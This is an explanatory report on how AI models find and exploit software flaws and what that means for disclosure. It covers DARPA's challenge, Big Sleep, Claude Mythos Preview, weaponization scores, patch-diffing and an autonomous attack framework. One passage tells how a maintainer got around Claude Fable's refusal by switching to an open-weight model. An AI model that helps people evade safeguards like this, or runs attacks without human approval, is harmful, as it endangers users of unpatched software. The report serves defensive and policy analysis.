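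To encourage the seven finalists to use their systems on real software, DARPA offered them another $1.4 million. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project, and DARPA tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. They had to adapt their systems, partly because maintainers need reports that a person can read, whereas in the contest the teams had submitted data to a scoring program.

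Theori now sells a system named Xint, while Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software and has helped the US health department look for flaws in medical devices. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to show interest. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, which its researcher Tyler Nighswander attributed partly to red tape and partly to organisations thinking their own staff are enough.

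### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep began as Project Naptime. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, presented it in June 2024. They gave a language model the tools a human researcher would use. It could browse the code, run Python scripts to build precise inputs, and watch the program in a debugger. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed. This check made it practical to start many independent attempts and keep the ones that worked.

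From the start, Google measured Naptime, a tool for defenders, partly by its ability to attack programs. Glazunov and Brand tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs from Meta. In one group of tasks, the model had to use a buffer overflow to make a program print a score that it could never reach in normal use, in effect a small exploit. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's own test and 1.00 with Naptime and 20 attempts per task. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

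In another group of tasks, the controller could confirm that a program had crashed, but someone still had to decide whether the crash mattered. Some of the programs had a second, much easier way to crash that Meta had not intended, and the models found it. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Google then turned Naptime into Big Sleep, with help from its AI laboratory DeepMind. In the first large trial, the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had left behind. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that attackers kept exploiting variants of already patched flaws, and that a known flaw gives a model a concrete place to begin.

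The agent, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, started with a vague idea that SQLite mishandled certain search conditions. Its first test failed because it relied on an add-on that was not installed. The agent rewrote the test around a built-in feature, and SQLite crashed because of a slightly different flaw from the one the agent was looking for. SQLite normally stores a column's number in a certain field, but uses −1 there to mean the row itself. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number and could write outside its memory as a result. Google's researchers noticed that the agent explained the problem much better once it had a crash to study. This is only one case, but it fits Carney's suggestion that finding a flaw helps to repair it.

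SQLite's developers received the report in early October 2024 and fixed the flaw the same day. It had not yet appeared in an official release, so an attacker could have done little with the knowledge. Google then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought that a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. The team had chosen SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a less serious flaw there earlier that year, during the AI Cyber Challenge.

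The next SQLite case is much harder to check. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw "known only to threat actors", and that Google had stopped an attack before it began. A Google spokesperson told the news site The Record that the company's threat intelligence group had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. According to the site's article, *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the group passed these limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw.

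Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues were. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* says it is unclear what information Big Sleep received and how Google knew that an attack was likely. SecurityWeek also found no public report of anyone exploiting a flaw in SQLite. The flaw is real and could corrupt memory, and SQLite's developers fixed it in version 3.50.2 in late June 2025. But the only evidence that attackers already knew of it is Google's statement, and outsiders cannot confirm that the flaw Big Sleep found was the one the attackers had.

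### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, needed much less supporting software than the systems built by DARPA's finalists and Google. Carlini and colleagues mostly relied on the short instruction and isolated machine already described. With this setup, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

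Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause in each attempt, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for full control over what the program does next. With one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored above 2 only once. Mythos Preview scored 5 on ten fully patched programs. A maintainer could use this scale to decide what to repair first, but it also ranks findings by how much they would help an attacker. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks worried them more than its skill at finding them.

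Partly for this reason, Anthropic limited access to the model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software so that they could search that software for flaws first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

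Most of the first flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues could not describe them. Instead, for several of the reports, they published a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the report's text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once the report is public, anyone can check that the code matches it. This lets a finder prove that a report existed on a certain date without telling attackers what it contains. Outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw is serious, or even real, until the report comes out.

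The published totals count different things and are easy to confuse. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), and the October figure comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck.

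| Date (2026) | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | High- or critical-severity flaws that partners found, mainly in their own software | over 10,000 | Anthropic |
| May | Suspected flaws of any severity in over 1,000 open-source projects | 23,019 | Anthropic |
| October | Flaws that the project had verified | at least 129,000 | The Hacker News |
| November | Findings in Anthropic's public list for open-source software | 37,966 | VulnCheck |
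| November | CVE records that credit Anthropic | 442 | VulnCheck |

The public list is much shorter than the October total at least partly because it leaves out the partners' own software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, and that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco may find and patch a flaw in its own products without it appearing on the list. VulnCheck's count of 217 findings marked as fixed has the same limit, but it still points to a large backlog in open-source projects.

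The partners' results are the strongest evidence that Mythos Preview is useful for defence. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. The model also built an exploit for wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

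The open-source figures are more mixed. By May, Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved such a high rating. An April check had looked better, with human reviewers agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. VulnCheck is sceptical of Anthropic's more recent claim that 94.2% of the findings are real, and notes that curl's maintainers declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still have been ordinary bugs. The difference between a bug and a vulnerability matters to a maintainer who has to read every report, and a crash detector can't determine which one a report describes.

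People fix flaws faster when they own the code they search. Anthropic's tool Claude Security scans a company's software and proposes patches. It uses Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to ordinary customers. In the three weeks after the tool's release, companies used the model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

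OpenAI has a comparable tool, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Carney lists OpenAI's models among the three that Team Atlanta's winning system used most. Microsoft has used Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner and has said that the number of patches it releases will keep growing for some time.

People disagree about how far Mythos Preview is ahead of other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the belief that it finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true", and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic's comparisons with Opus 4.6 don't resolve this, because they don't include other companies' models. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, but this doesn't directly test Schneier's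 claim, which is about finding flaws.

The two sides disagree less about finding flaws than they seem to. Anthropic agrees that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and says Mythos Preview is better mainly at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Nighswander, whose company sells a competing system, told Cybersecurity Dive that Mythos was "very cool" but that his field had been living in this world for a while.

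## How much a rumour, a proof of concept or a patch gives an attacker

An attacker who hears a rumour that something is wrong with an image reader has far more work left to do than one who downloads a finished exploit. Both have dual-use information, so calling it "dual-use" does little to help a maintainer decide what to publish. The amount of work an attacker would still have to do is a more useful guide.

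| What the thief has | Example from the image reader | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | "It mishandles lengths somewhere" | Find the mistake, trigger it, build an exploit |
| Description | "The loop relies on the length written in the file" | Trigger the mistake, build an exploit |
| Proof of concept | The file that declares 60,000 bytes and carries ten | Build an exploit |
| Patch | The new line that compares the two lengths | Work out what the line prevents, trigger the mistake in the old version, build an exploit |
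| Exploit | A method that makes a website send back pieces of passwords | Find a website that runs the old version |

The order of the table is only rough. A patch shows exactly where the mistake is but includes no file that triggers it, so an attacker may learn more from a good proof of concept. The patch comes later in the table partly because it comes later in the life of a flaw. The other reason is that its maker has to give it to everyone it is meant to protect, and any of them could be an attacker, whereas a finder can keep a proof of concept private.

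### Four levels of proof of concept

Proofs of concept vary most in how much they give an attacker, from a crash that can't be developed further to code a thief could use the same day. The Task Weaponization Score, a 1-to-4 scale that Saebo and colleagues devised for *CyberDualEval*, sorts them by the work that remains and who could do it.

| Level | What the holder gets | Who could finish the work | Example |
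|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crash or other sign that the flaw is real | An expert exploit developer | A crash in the text editor Notepad++ |
| 2 | Some control, but too little to be useful alone | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | A memory error in the Chrome browser that might allow more than a crash |
| 3 | A dangerous ability that still needs adapting or combining with something else | An experienced engineer who tests systems by attacking them | A flaw in the program PrivateGPT that lets an outsider send requests to private parts of a network |
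| 4 | The harm itself, or harm after a trivial change such as a different file name | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | A flaw in the program e-management that lets an outsider run commands on the server |

The weaponization score rates the effort needed to turn a proof of concept into an attack, whereas a CVSS score rates severity. The Chrome flaw could be very serious in the hands of a capable attacker and still score only 2.

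To score the test's 430 flaws, three researchers read a description of each one and imagined the mildest proof of concept that would still demonstrate the flaw. They had instructions to ignore any stated purpose, such as research or authorised testing, and to consider only what someone could do next with the result.

The raters gave 193 of the flaws a 4 and 99 a 1. They pictured the mildest possible proof of each flaw, so a 4 means that no mild proof exists. For example, to show that a server will run a stranger's command, a researcher has to make it run one, and an attacker then only needs to change the command. The share of 4s would probably be lower among flaws in general, because about four-fifths of these flaws came from two public collections, one of flaws with verified exploits and the other of flaws in web applications and similar services, where this kind of mistake is common.

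### What a proof of concept adds to a description

Saebo and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict how much work a proof of concept saves. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Each model received a vulnerable program's source code and a description of its flaw, and had to produce a working exploit. In one of two conditions, it also received a working proof of concept. Each attempt could use up to five million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

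The researchers checked the results automatically. For a program that runs as a service, they planted a random secret in two copies, one vulnerable and one patched, and ran the model's script on both. The script had to recover the secret from the vulnerable copy and fail on the patched one, so a model got no credit for breaking in through some other flaw.

| Level of the proof of concept | Flaws | DeepSeek without it | DeepSeek with it | MiMo without it | MiMo with it |
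|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

At level 4, the proof of concept cut DeepSeek's failures from twelve to one and MiMo's from six to one. The definition of level 4 nearly guarantees this result, so it mainly confirms that the raters recognised near-finished exploits. The level 3 results are more informative but less certain. MiMo gained seven successes and DeepSeek only three, and three out of 24 could easily be luck. With the proof of concept, both models also used far fewer tokens at both levels. Token use measures saved work more directly, and the saving would matter to an attacker who pays for every attempt.

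The level 1 results are weak evidence of how much a crash helps an attacker. The experiment included twelve level 1 flaws, and for nine of them the researchers had no known exploit to check their test against. The models succeeded on none of those nine. This may be because a crash gives an attacker little help, or because those flaws could not be exploited with any starting information.

The two columns without a proof of concept may be the more worrying. With only the source code and a description, DeepSeek exploited 29 of the 51 flaws at levels 3 and 4, and MiMo exploited 32. So for more than half of these flaws, publishing a careful description but holding back the proof of concept would not have stopped an attacker with a free model.

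These were all known flaws, and many had public exploits that the models may have seen in training. That would make a description look more useful than it is for a new flaw. The researchers also left out any flaw they could not build an automatic check for, so the sample is not random. The raters often disagreed, about 13% of the time by more than one level, which makes the scores somewhat uncertain. The scores also describe an imagined minimal proof of concept, while a real one, from a person or a model, may contain more than it needs to.

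A smaller experiment in the same study measured how much the earlier stages help with the later ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, first analysed each of 50 flaws, then wrote a proof of concept, then attempted an exploit. The exploit stage took an average of 15.2 turns when the model started every stage afresh, and 5.3 when it could still see its earlier work. Its success rate on the risky tasks rose by only six percentage points, so in this single run the earlier work mostly saved effort and did little to help the model write exploits it couldn't otherwise have written.

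### Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills

A description helps an attacker much less when the flaw is in a well-protected program. ExploitGym, another test, contains 898 known flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine and ordinary programs. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to use it to run code of its own choosing. The programmer Simon Willison quotes some of the results in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 flaws, and the other models succeeded on fewer than 15 each, apart from a few stronger ones. The test's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack, but most of the models failed on nearly all of those too.

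Claude Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped early, according to its records. Such low scores are weak evidence that a flaw is safe to describe, since a more persistent attacker might have continued.

The few systems that did well on such tests raise the question of what had improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, assesses the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them and reaches a different conclusion about each.

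To measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities, the reviewers combined about fifteen tests into an index and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had found the two models equally good, but they had either looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

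The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The available tests of finding flaws in source code had become too easy to separate the best models, so the reviewers looked at the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given the organisations in Project Glasswing both the new model and a large budget for using it, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program.

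The best case against a jump in AI's ability to find flaws comes from curl, whose developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, which was low severity. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found issues to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. That case looks weaker now than it did in June, because up to 15 of the curl reports in VulnCheck's November count may be real vulnerabilities that earlier searches missed. Nobody has shown how much of the difference came from better models rather than longer searching.

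The review shows that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but does not establish whether it was also better at finding them. This casts doubt on treating a model's "cyber capability" as a single quantity. Epoch AI's own index has this problem because it consists mostly of tests of exploiting, so a model that improved only at finding flaws would score barely higher. A government that used such an index to decide which models were dangerous would learn little about which ones were useful to maintainers.

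The two skills still help each other. The review attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A developer who wanted a model that could find flaws but not exploit them would probably have to accept more false alarms.

An attacker benefits from getting better at exploiting flaws, even without getting better at finding them. This shortens the last step in every row of the table at the start of this section except the one for the exploit itself. The same published description becomes more dangerous each time a better exploit writer comes out, even if nobody learns anything new about the flaw.

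### How a patch reveals the flaw

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them. For open-source software, a standard tool lists every line that a programmer added or removed. In the image reader, the only change is the check that rejects a file whose stated length is greater than its actual length. An attacker who reads it learns where the mistake was and which files the old version mishandled. The change alone doesn't give the attacker a reason to think the flaw is worth exploiting, but a maintainer who marks it as a security fix does.

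Real updates are messier, since one release may contain hundreds of changes, most of them unrelated to security. With commercial software, the attacker usually has only the compiled programs and must compare their machine instructions, then work out which differences matter. People with the right training have done this for decades, but it used to take them days or weeks for each patch, which gave users some time to install it.

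In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could do much of this work. Their system compared the unpatched and patched versions of a program to find checks that the patch had added. It then calculated an input that the unpatched version would accept and the new check would reject, which is the kind of input the patch was meant to stop. The system worked on five Microsoft programs, using patches Microsoft had released through Windows Update, and the calculation took minutes at most.

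Some of what Brumley and colleagues called exploits would count here as proofs of concept, because the input might only crash the program. The method also depended on the patch adding a check on incoming data, so it worked less well if the programmers had fixed the flaw by redesigning the code. Still, the result was a concern for anyone who sends out updates in stages because, as the researchers pointed out, whoever receives a patch first could use it to attack people still waiting for it.

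A language model can read a change to a program in any form, including the programmer's comments on it. Agents should therefore be able to fill the gap in the older method, and in November 2026 Google reported that attackers were using them to do so.

### Google's report of an automated framework

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that studies attackers, found and named "exploit_agent". The team reported it in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The system uses several AI agents, running on both leading commercial models and models the attackers host themselves, to continuously compare the code of widely used software before and after patches. When a patch appears, the system infers what was wrong, drafts an exploit and runs it against targets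 without human approval.

Google's analysts believe that this was the first attack in which AI carried out every stage with no human involved. They attribute it to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in the code, but they have not named a group or a state. Data on one of the attackers' servers indicated that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The attackers gave up stealth for speed and left many traces, which may be why Google could describe the operation in such detail.

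The report is good evidence that someone built such a system and used it against real targets. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also describes the system as used in real attacks. The report is weaker evidence of how well the method works. Otto's account doesn't include the number of successful break-ins, a list of the patches that led to exploits, or the typical time from patch to attack. The attackers also used scripts to guess passwords, so they may have broken into some victims' systems without using patches.

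Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These flaws had no patches when they were first exploited, so attackers cannot have found them by comparing patches. The rise suggests that attackers are finding or buying more undiscovered flaws.

After PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them did not work. Google thinks AI probably wrote many of them. Broken exploits are a nuisance for defenders, who have to sort them from the working ones, but a few working exploits are enough to attack every server still running the old version.

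Maintainers have long published security fixes under dull descriptions and hoped that nobody would notice. This could work when attackers read the announcements and chose which patches were worth their time. It probably works much less well against a system such as exploit_agent, which compares the code before and after every change.

### A rumour about cohttp

Open-source maintainers usually discuss a fix in public before they release it, so an attacker can read it before users can install it. The cohttp case from August 2026 shows that defenders may have little time, and that an attacker may not need the fix.

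Cohttp is a library for serving web pages from programs written in OCaml. It had a directory traversal flaw, a common type that lets an outsider read files outside the folder a website is meant to publish. According to OCaml's security notice, *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), someone reported the flaw privately on 11 August, the proposed fix became public on 14 August, and the repaired version came out on 20 August. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits Sapphire Livingstone with finding and reporting the flaw and helping to fix it, and asks users to upgrade as soon as possible.

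The fix was released nine days after the flaw was reported. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who maintains OCaml and worked on the fix, wrote that a release within a week or two was normally reasonable. This time, about ten minutes after the fix went up for discussion, his own website began to receive requests that tested for this type of flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for changes.

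Madhavapeddy then asked whether anyone could have attacked even earlier. He gave his AI agents a rough description of the flaw, without the fix, and they found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that just "the *rumour* of a security issue" seemed to be enough. He could have exploited the flaw well before a public patch existed. When Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused the task, he switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

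Both of his observations are important if they hold generally, but both need caution. Directory traversal is an old and common type of flaw, so attackers constantly send websites requests of this kind. The ten-minute interval is striking, but only one site received the requests, and the timing could be a coincidence. An attacker who tests for a flaw also has more to do before an attack succeeds.

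The experiment with the agents was informal. Madhavapeddy knew that the flaw was real and could recognise the right answer, while an attacker who follows a rumour may spend money looking for a flaw that does not exist. It would also help to know how the same agents did without a hint. If they found the flaw anyway, the rumour added only a reason to look, though that still has some value to an attacker with a thousand programs to choose from.

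A hint probably helps an attacker most when the program is small and the type of flaw is familiar, as with cohttp. A rumour that "there is a memory error in the Linux kernel" doesn't narrow the search, because it is almost always true. Google's account of using Big Sleep on SQLite, if accurate, suggests that vague clues can also work on a more heavily tested program.

The PHP flaws also produced a rumour, and more people were watching. According to a timeline that Willison quotes, word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were due, and the project brought its release forward by a day. In the confusion, Calif, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working on several targets. The video contained only a few extra details, and the firm deleted it, but copies spread on social media and helped other people write proofs of concept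 sooner. Such a video falls between a rumour and a description. Viewers get no usable file, but they learn that the attack works and roughly what it looks like, so they know it is worth trying again after a failed attempt.

Users wait longer than attackers for the same information. Debian's page on the cohttp flaw, *CVE-2026-82481*, listed every version supplied with that free operating system as vulnerable even after the repaired version was out. Delays in assigning CVE numbers make this worse. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, told other developers that GitHub used to assign a number in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. Rclone therefore ships security fixes before they have a number. An attacker who reads the code can start at once, while a company that relies on lists of CVE numbers to decide what to update does not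 yet know there is a fix to install.

Willison concludes from Madhavapeddy's experience that the usual embargo, in which a small group keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a fix, no longer suits open-source projects. A safer conclusion from this evidence is that an embargo still works if nothing leaks, but a partial leak, which used to be fairly harmless, may now be almost as bad as a full one.

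### Which defensive outputs are nearly harmless

Some information produced by defensive work is of almost no use to an attacker. Anthropic's totals for suspected flaws across a thousand projects, for example, do not link any flaw to a particular program. The fingerprints that Anthropic published for its unfinished reports are equally unhelpful on their own. But if a finder publishes a fingerprint and names the program, readers have a rumour with added assurance that it is true, which may be too much to reveal about a library the size of cohttp.

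Publishing a patch is nearly harmless once no unpatched copies remain. MongoDB had already patched its cloud service when it published the MongoBleed record, but some servers that other people ran were still unpatched. A company that controls all the machines can explain a flaw fully once it has updated them. An open-source maintainer can't wait until every copy is updated, because some users never update, and the fix is public from the day discussion of it starts. Many projects also add a test with each fix to catch the flaw if it returns. If the test contains the input that triggered the flaw, publishing it with the patch gives attackers a proof of concept. The maintainer could often hold the test back for a few weeks with little downside.

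Descriptions are the hardest to judge, because the same amount of detail can help an attacker much more with one flaw than with another. In ExploitGym, most models given descriptions of memory errors in browsers or operating systems could not exploit them, though the strongest models could exploit a substantial share, and that share is growing. For a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a web server, a clear description is nearly an exploit. A publisher who applies one rule to both kinds of flaw, such as "describe the flaw but withhold the proof of concept", will be too strict with the first or too lax with the second.

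Finders have more choice about what to disclose in a proof of concept. To test a repair of the image reader, its maker needs only the file that trips the memory checker. A version that pulls pieces of passwords out of a website doesn't help with the repair, so the finder never has to write it. On the present evidence, a crash file at level 1 is a small risk even if it leaks. Some risk remains because Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, as Epoch AI reports. A rater who scores each flaw separately would miss this.

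Defenders do not always have this choice. The 193 flaws at level 4 have no mild proof, so any demonstration of one needs the same protection as an exploit. Sometimes a defender also needs the stronger proof, as with the old FreeBSD flaw that had looked unexploitable.

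## How often separate searchers find the same flaw

An attacker may find the same flaw as a defender without any hint from them. Security researchers call this rediscovery. Suppose the engineer finds the missing check in the image reader. If no thief would ever have noticed it, the repair removes little danger and keeping the flaw secret does users little harm. But the repair is urgent, and secrecy protects nobody, if a thief probably has it already or soon will.

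*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a report's value depends on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. If a second engineer would have reported the missing check a week later, the first report saved users one week of danger.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the engineer and the thief, working separately, each list 100 of them. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of finding any given flaw, so the chance that both find it is 1 in 100, and about 10 flaws should be on both lists. If the engineer repairs every flaw on the engineer's list, the thief still has about 90 to use.

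Some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are easy, and each searcher has a 0.7 chance of finding each one. The other 900 are hard, with a chance of 1/30 each. Each searcher still finds about 100 flaws, 70 easy and 30 hard, but the two now share about 50: 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 easy flaws and 900 × 1/30 × 1/30 = 1 hard one. The same amount of repair work therefore removes about half of the thief's collection.

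In general, the expected number of shared flaws is the sum, over all flaws, of p × q, where p is the engineer's chance of finding that flaw and q is the thief's. The sum is large when the same flaws are easy for both to find. It can also be smaller than in the first example, because if the engineer searches only one half of the program and the thief only the other, they can each find 100 flaws and share none.

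An average rate can therefore mislead anyone deciding what to do about a particular flaw. In the second example the average is 50%, but the thief has found 70% of the easy flaws and only about 3% of the hard ones. Even a hard flaw may not stay secret if many people are looking. If twenty thieves search separately, the chance that at least one finds a given hard flaw is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%.

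A large overlap also doesn't mean that few flaws are left. Suppose someone compared the two lists of 100 and saw 50 flaws in common. If they assumed that all flaws were equally easy to find, they would estimate a total of 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 flaws, but the program has 1,000.

### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's count

Rescorla's worry that repairing one flaw in a thousand leaves a program about as unsafe as before depends on overlap being rare. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compares the two choices open to the first person to find a flaw. If the finder tells the maker, a patch comes out, attackers learn from it, and they break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which has a chance p. That attacker exploits it in secret, at a cost C_priv,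 until somebody notices, and then the public attacks follow as well. Telling the maker reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose attackers would break into 100 websites after the patch and 20 in secret. For disclosure to reduce break-ins, p must then exceed 100/120, or 83%. If the numbers were reversed, p would only need to exceed 17%. Rescorla expected more break-ins after the patch than in secret, because few attackers share a secret flaw, while many users take months to install a patch. He added that more automatic patching would lower C_pub and strengthen the case for disclosure.

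Rescorla had no count of rediscoveries, so he estimated p indirectly. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so two searchers will seldom find the same one unless few flaws remain. He used a public database to check whether discoveries slowed down as programs aged. He found no reliable sign of a slowdown in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Even when he pooled all his data in a way that exaggerated the decline, a flaw had a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded there was little evidence that disclosing flaws was worthwhile, but warned that the data were poor.

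Critics challenged the assumption that flaws are found in random order. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, the programmer Thor Lancelot Simon objected that long experience had shown that different people find much the same flaws. Rescorla (2004) agreed that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. He also asked, in a message that Simon (2004) quoted, why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs if two people auditing the same code find the same mistakes. Simon replied, in a message that Wash (2004) quoted, that finding such errors takes "a sort of critical mass of interest".

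In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment counted independent rediscoveries using Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one person for the same flaw. To rule out people who had worked together, Ozment looked for a public report or an email in which at least one of them confirmed an independent discovery. Of the 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside finders from 2002 to 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The true rate is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later finder.

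Ozment took this as proof that nobody can treat p as zero, which is fair, but it does not show that p is high enough to justify disclosure. With a p of 7.7%, Rescorla's formula favours telling the maker only if secret attacks would do more than twelve times as much harm as public ones. However, Ozment could count only second reports that arrived before the patch, usually within three months, whereas the p in the formula covers the whole time the flaw would otherwise have stayed in use.

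Rescorla's steady stream of discoveries is compatible with Ozment's duplicates. In the example with 100 easy flaws, searchers keep finding the same easy ones while nearly all of the 900 hard ones remain unfound. Rescorla himself thought something like this was likely. Ozment also gave reasons why some flaws are easy for everyone to find at the same time. People use similar tools, the critical part of a program may be small, and news of a new kind of target attracts many searchers. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the same kind of software as the image reader.

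### Why two estimates from 2017 disagree

Ablon and Bogart (2017) wrote *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, using the records of a private group that writes exploits. They call the group BUSBY and treat it as a stand-in for a state's hackers. Its records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016.

To measure rediscovery, Ablon and Bogart divided those 14 years into equal periods. At the end of each period, they calculated the share of BUSBY's secret flaws that other people had made public, then removed those flaws and carried the rest forward. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 5.76% for one-year periods. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the share was 40%. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

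Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used the makers' own records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. An earlier version, which Herr and Schneier (2017) summarised in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, had put the rate at 15 to 20%. The team then removed many of Chrome's "duplicates" after learning that they came from Google's own automated fuzzer or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

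| Study | Who found the flaw | Period counted | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Two or more people who reported it to Microsoft | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private exploit group, then someone who made it public | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | One year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Two parties who reported it to the maker | Until the patch | 12.7% (OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9%) |

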